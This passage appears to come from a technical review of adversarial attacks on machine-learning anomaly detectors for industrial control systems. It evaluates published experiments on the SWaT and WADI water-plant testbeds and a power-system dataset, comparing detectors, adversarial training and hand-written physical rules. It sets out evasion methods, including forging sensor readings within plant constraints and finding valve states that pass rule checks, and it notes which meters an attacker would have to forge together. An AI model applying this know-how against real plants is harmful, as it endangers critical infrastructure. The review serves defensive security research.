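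In the linear model from the first section, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), altering each feature by 0.1 could lower the score on the input (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) from 0.3 to −0.05. If the second feature is a meter whose reading must equal the sum of the other two, the worst possible alteration is (0.3, 0.6, 0.3), which lowers the score by only 0.15. The model therefore already withstands every feasible attack of that size on this input. Adversarial training that ignored the rule would change the weights to resist an input that a check of the meter readings would reject.

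But the rule doesn't limit the size of an alteration. If the attacker can move the first and third readings by 0.3, the input (0.1, 0.6, 0.5) still obeys the rule and scores −0.15, so the model gets it wrong. It would be better to train on large alterations that obey the rule than on small ones in every direction.

### How far the constraints protect

Li and colleagues built an attack that respects such rules. For an equality, it chooses some of the changes freely and calculates the rest from them. For an inequality, it moves freely until a step would break the rule, then treats the rule as an equality and moves along the boundary. They applied it to SWaT's flow meters, using three rules that every normal record in the dataset obeys and that the plant's managers confirmed. One rule requires two meters to agree within a small tolerance.

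The detector is a classifier trained to separate normal readings from readings with random noise added. It was 97.2% accurate on ordinary test data. The table shows the percentage of altered records the detector caught and the average size of the alterations (the square root of the sum of squared changes).

| Attacker | 2 meters: detected | 2 meters: size | 7 meters: detected | 7 meters: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
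| Knows the model and all readings, ignores the rules | 0 | 3.24 | 0 | 4.31 |
| Knows the model and all readings, obeys the rules | 0 | 0.74 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Knows only the forged meters' readings, obeys the rules | 1.3 | 0.31 | 1.1 | 0.41 |

The rules made the alterations about four times smaller for an attacker with full knowledge, but hardly easier to detect. The smaller size is not clear evidence of protection, because the search stops at the first alteration that fools the model and doesn't show how large a feasible alteration could be. The slowest attack took 0.45 seconds, fast enough for a plant that records data once a second. Li and colleagues tested no defence, and their detector's task was to recognise random noise, which is quite different from recognising a real attack.

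*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* extends the search to nonlinear rules, such as limits on the ratio of two readings. It penalises each broken rule and increases the weight of that penalty for as long as the rule stays broken. An attack counts as successful only if it fools the model and obeys every rule. By that measure, the method's success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier method, in tests that included data from cyber-physical systems. It can also learn the rules from recorded data, so keeping them secret may not help much.

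### Noise on SWaT and WADI

Jia and colleagues attacked detectors on both testbeds. They assume an insider who knows the prediction model completely, which Wang and colleagues consider less realistic for these systems. Their method resembles FGSM. It adds noise that increases the prediction error during normal operation, to cause false alarms, and noise that reduces the error during an attack. It changes each sensor reading by 1% or 10%, and in some tests it also flips the reported states of valves and pumps.

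The paper gives precision, recall and accuracy, from which the approximate false alarm rate follows. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Noise | SWaT: accuracy | SWaT: attacks detected | SWaT: false alarms | WADI: accuracy | WADI: attacks detected | WADI: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 86 | 5 | 71 | 70 | 28 |
| Sensors, 1% | 52 | 53 | 49 | 53 | 65 | 55 |
| Sensors, 10% | 49 | 58 | 73 | 50 | 67 | 61 |
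| Sensors (1%) and actuators | 52 | 50 | 46 | 33 | 96 | about 100 |
| Sensors (10%) and actuators | 29 | 84 | 78 | 32 | 95 | about 100 |

On WADI, accuracy fell almost entirely because of false alarms. Noise on the sensors hid few additional attacks, and noise on the actuators made the detector flag almost everything. So many false alarms would make the detector useless to an operator, but that is a different failure from missing an attack. On SWaT, however, 1% sensor noise hid many attacks.

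The SWaT rows are not strictly comparable. Jia and colleagues label a record as an attack when a reading leaves its permitted range, and they relabel the records after adding noise. Judging by the figures, attacks made up about 60% of the records without noise and 11% with the strongest noise, so the noise changed the correct labels as well as the detector's predictions. Jia and colleagues did not test whether an attack disguised this way could damage the plant.

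### Classifiers trained on altered records

Jia and colleagues' defence left the anomaly detector unchanged and added separate classifiers trained to distinguish original records from altered ones. These are detectors of adversarial examples, in the terms of the first section. The table shows their accuracy on SWaT in per cent, with the neural network's result first and the random forest's second. Half the test records were altered, so 50 is no better than guessing.

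| Noise in training | Test: sensors, 1% | Test: sensors, 10% | Test: sensors (1%) and actuators | Test: sensors (10%) and actuators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, 1% | 99 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 78 / 99 | 96 / 99 |
| Sensors, 10% | 50 / 50 | 99 / 99 | 54 / 50 | 64 / 99 |
| Sensors (1%) and actuators | 50 / 52 | 50 / 56 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 |
| Sensors (10%) and actuators | 50 / 50 | 50 / 94 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 100 |

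Both classifiers recognised the noise they had trained on almost perfectly, but often missed other noise completely. Training on the faintest noise generalised best to other noise. On WADI, the forest scored at least 99% in every combination, while the neural network again failed on sensor noise after training on noise that included the actuators.

The high scores may be partly due to the attack's regularity. It changes sensor readings by a fixed percentage, which could leave a recognisable pattern, as FGSM does in IoT records. An attacker who varied the percentage would be harder to detect. Jia and colleagues also didn't test the finished classifiers on new noise computed against them.

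Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, had labelled attacks, so they could use ordinary adversarial training. Their data had 128 features and came from a laboratory model of a power system. They altered records with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which repeatedly changes the few features that most affect a model's decision. They computed the alterations on a neural network and transferred them to a random forest and a single decision tree. They then retrained each of these two models on a fifth of the altered records from the JSMA setting that had harmed it most.

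After retraining, the F1 score averaged over both classes rose by 2 points to 0.76 for the random forest and by 11 points to 0.80 for the decision tree. The tree's earlier score of 0.69 was its highest under any attack setting, so the 11-point gain seems to be the difference between its best scores before and after retraining. The tree improved significantly in only about 30% of the attack settings, while the forest improved in all of them.

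False alarms were a bigger problem. Before retraining, the forest flagged 6,149 of the 8,989 unaltered benign test records (68%), and the tree flagged 59%. Anthi and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates for the retrained models, so we cannot tell whether either became usable.

*Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent SWaT experiment that used adversarial examples in place of labelled attacks. The researchers used JSMA to produce 112,480 altered records, added them to the normal week of data and trained three classifiers. They tested these on the four days of recorded attacks and report 95% accuracy. Since 88% of the test records are normal, a model that never raises an alarm scores 88%, and their random forest never raised one. The best model, which used gradient boosting, detected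 34,060 of the 53,900 attack records (63%) with no false alarms. A single decision tree detected 59% in its best run but only 46 records in its average run.

Mustafa and colleagues describe the attacks as unseen, but the classifiers had trained on altered versions of the test records, because JSMA had generated the training examples from the same four days of data. The test also contained only the original attacks, none of them altered to evade detection. It therefore shows that adversarial examples can help a classifier learn to recognise attacks, at least when the examples are made from those same attacks, but it doesn't measure resistance to evasion.

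### Checking the rules directly

SWaT also has 23 hand-written rules that relate its sensors to its actuators. For example, if the level in the first tank falls to 500 mm or less, the inlet valve must be open 12 seconds later. These rules need no training data, and an operator can tell from an alarm which rule was broken.

In Jia and colleagues' tests, the rules caught 88% of the records altered with the strongest noise. Seven rules never caught anything, while 71% of the caught records broke the same rule, which requires two pumps to be off when a chemical reading is low. If most of those records broke no other rule, an attacker who learned to satisfy that one would have avoided most of the alarms.

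The attacker did better with a genetic algorithm, which tried different combinations of reported valve and pump states using only one piece of feedback, whether each combination passed the rules. These records passed all the rules and still reduced the learned detector's accuracy to 40%. In a real plant, each failed attempt could raise an alarm, so this attacker would need a copy of the rule checker to practise on. WADI had no rule checker to test.

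The rules mainly caught impossible actuator states. Jia and colleagues note that small changes to sensor readings rarely affect a rule's outcome, so the 1% sensor noise that hid many SWaT attacks from the learned detector would probably have passed the rules as well. Adversarial training is more useful against this kind of noise, because each altered reading is plausible on its own and the evidence of an attack is in how the readings fit together over time. It is less useful against a flipped pump state that a single rule can catch with certainty.

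A rule stops working when the attacker controls every sensor in it. In the pipe example, an attacker who controls all three meters can replace 9.5, 5 and 4 with 12, 6.5 and 5, and the first still exceeds the sum of the others. An attacker who controls only the first meter can't report less than 9 without breaking the rule. Overlapping rules make forgery harder. One of SWaT's flow meters, FIT501, must agree with FIT401 and balance against three other meters. To shift FIT501 by more than the tolerances allow, an attacker has to forge FIT401 and at least one of those three too. Protecting FIT401 alone, for example with separate wiring, would keep FIT501 close to its true value.

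In Li and colleagues' seven-meter test, the attacker controlled every meter used in the three rules, so the rules gave no warning and the learned detector was the only defence. Adversarial training might have helped the detector catch unusual combinations of readings. But if the forged readings match another normal state of the plant, as they can in a power grid, only a measurement the attacker doesn't control can reveal them.
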